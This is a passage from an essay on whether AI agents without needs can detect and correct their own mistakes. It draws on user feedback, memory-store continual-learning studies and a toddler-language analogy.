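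The agent also doesn't have to need the library itself to find out that it is missing. A user who needs it can complain, which gives the agent evidence that the tests didn't. Even without the complaint, the agent might have found the problem by comparing its work with the request, which was to build a library. Claude Haiku did something similar when it compared its answers with the list of conditions.

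It therefore does not follow that a system without needs cannot correct itself. But a system can correct a mistake only if something can reveal it. People's needs reveal some of their mistakes without anyone having to design a test. A model without needs depends more on the question, its tools and other people to reveal its mistakes, and it may stop correcting itself too early if they supply the wrong standard.

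### Whether the lesson lasts

Reynolds counts a chatbot's correction for a vegan cook as genuine, even though it may not outlast the conversation. That seems right, since a person with severe memory loss can correct a sum on the page in front of her, even if she will forget it by tomorrow and so can't learn from the mistake.

Companies can make lessons last by training a model further, as Cursor does with Composer, or by storing the lessons outside the model. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents whose weights didn't change kept lessons from feedback in a memory store and were given each task four times. With one kind of feedback, called instruction, they solved 22 tasks that they never solved without the memory. With another kind, called experience, an agent kept 88% of the solutions it had already found.

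The experiment couldn't show whether the agents had learned anything more general than the answers to particular tasks, because it didn't include new kinds of task. The researchers point to earlier work on coding as evidence that the lessons apply more broadly. The feedback in the experiment was also perfectly reliable, whereas real users may complain late, complain about the wrong thing or leave.

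*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reported in October that agents still couldn't reliably improve from experience over long periods of use. It proposes that agents use their results to learn how to manage memory as well as what to store in it. For example, an agent might find that it keeps too many notes about particular users and too few about why its repairs fail.

A system can retain what it learns without having needs, but needs that recur help expose mistakes. If the toddler has learned the wrong word for milk, she will probably find out when she is thirsty again tomorrow. A mistaken note in an agent's memory can go unnoticed until a task depends on it. An agent that orders milk for a shop every morning gets much the same daily test as the toddler, as long as somebody tells it what arrived.
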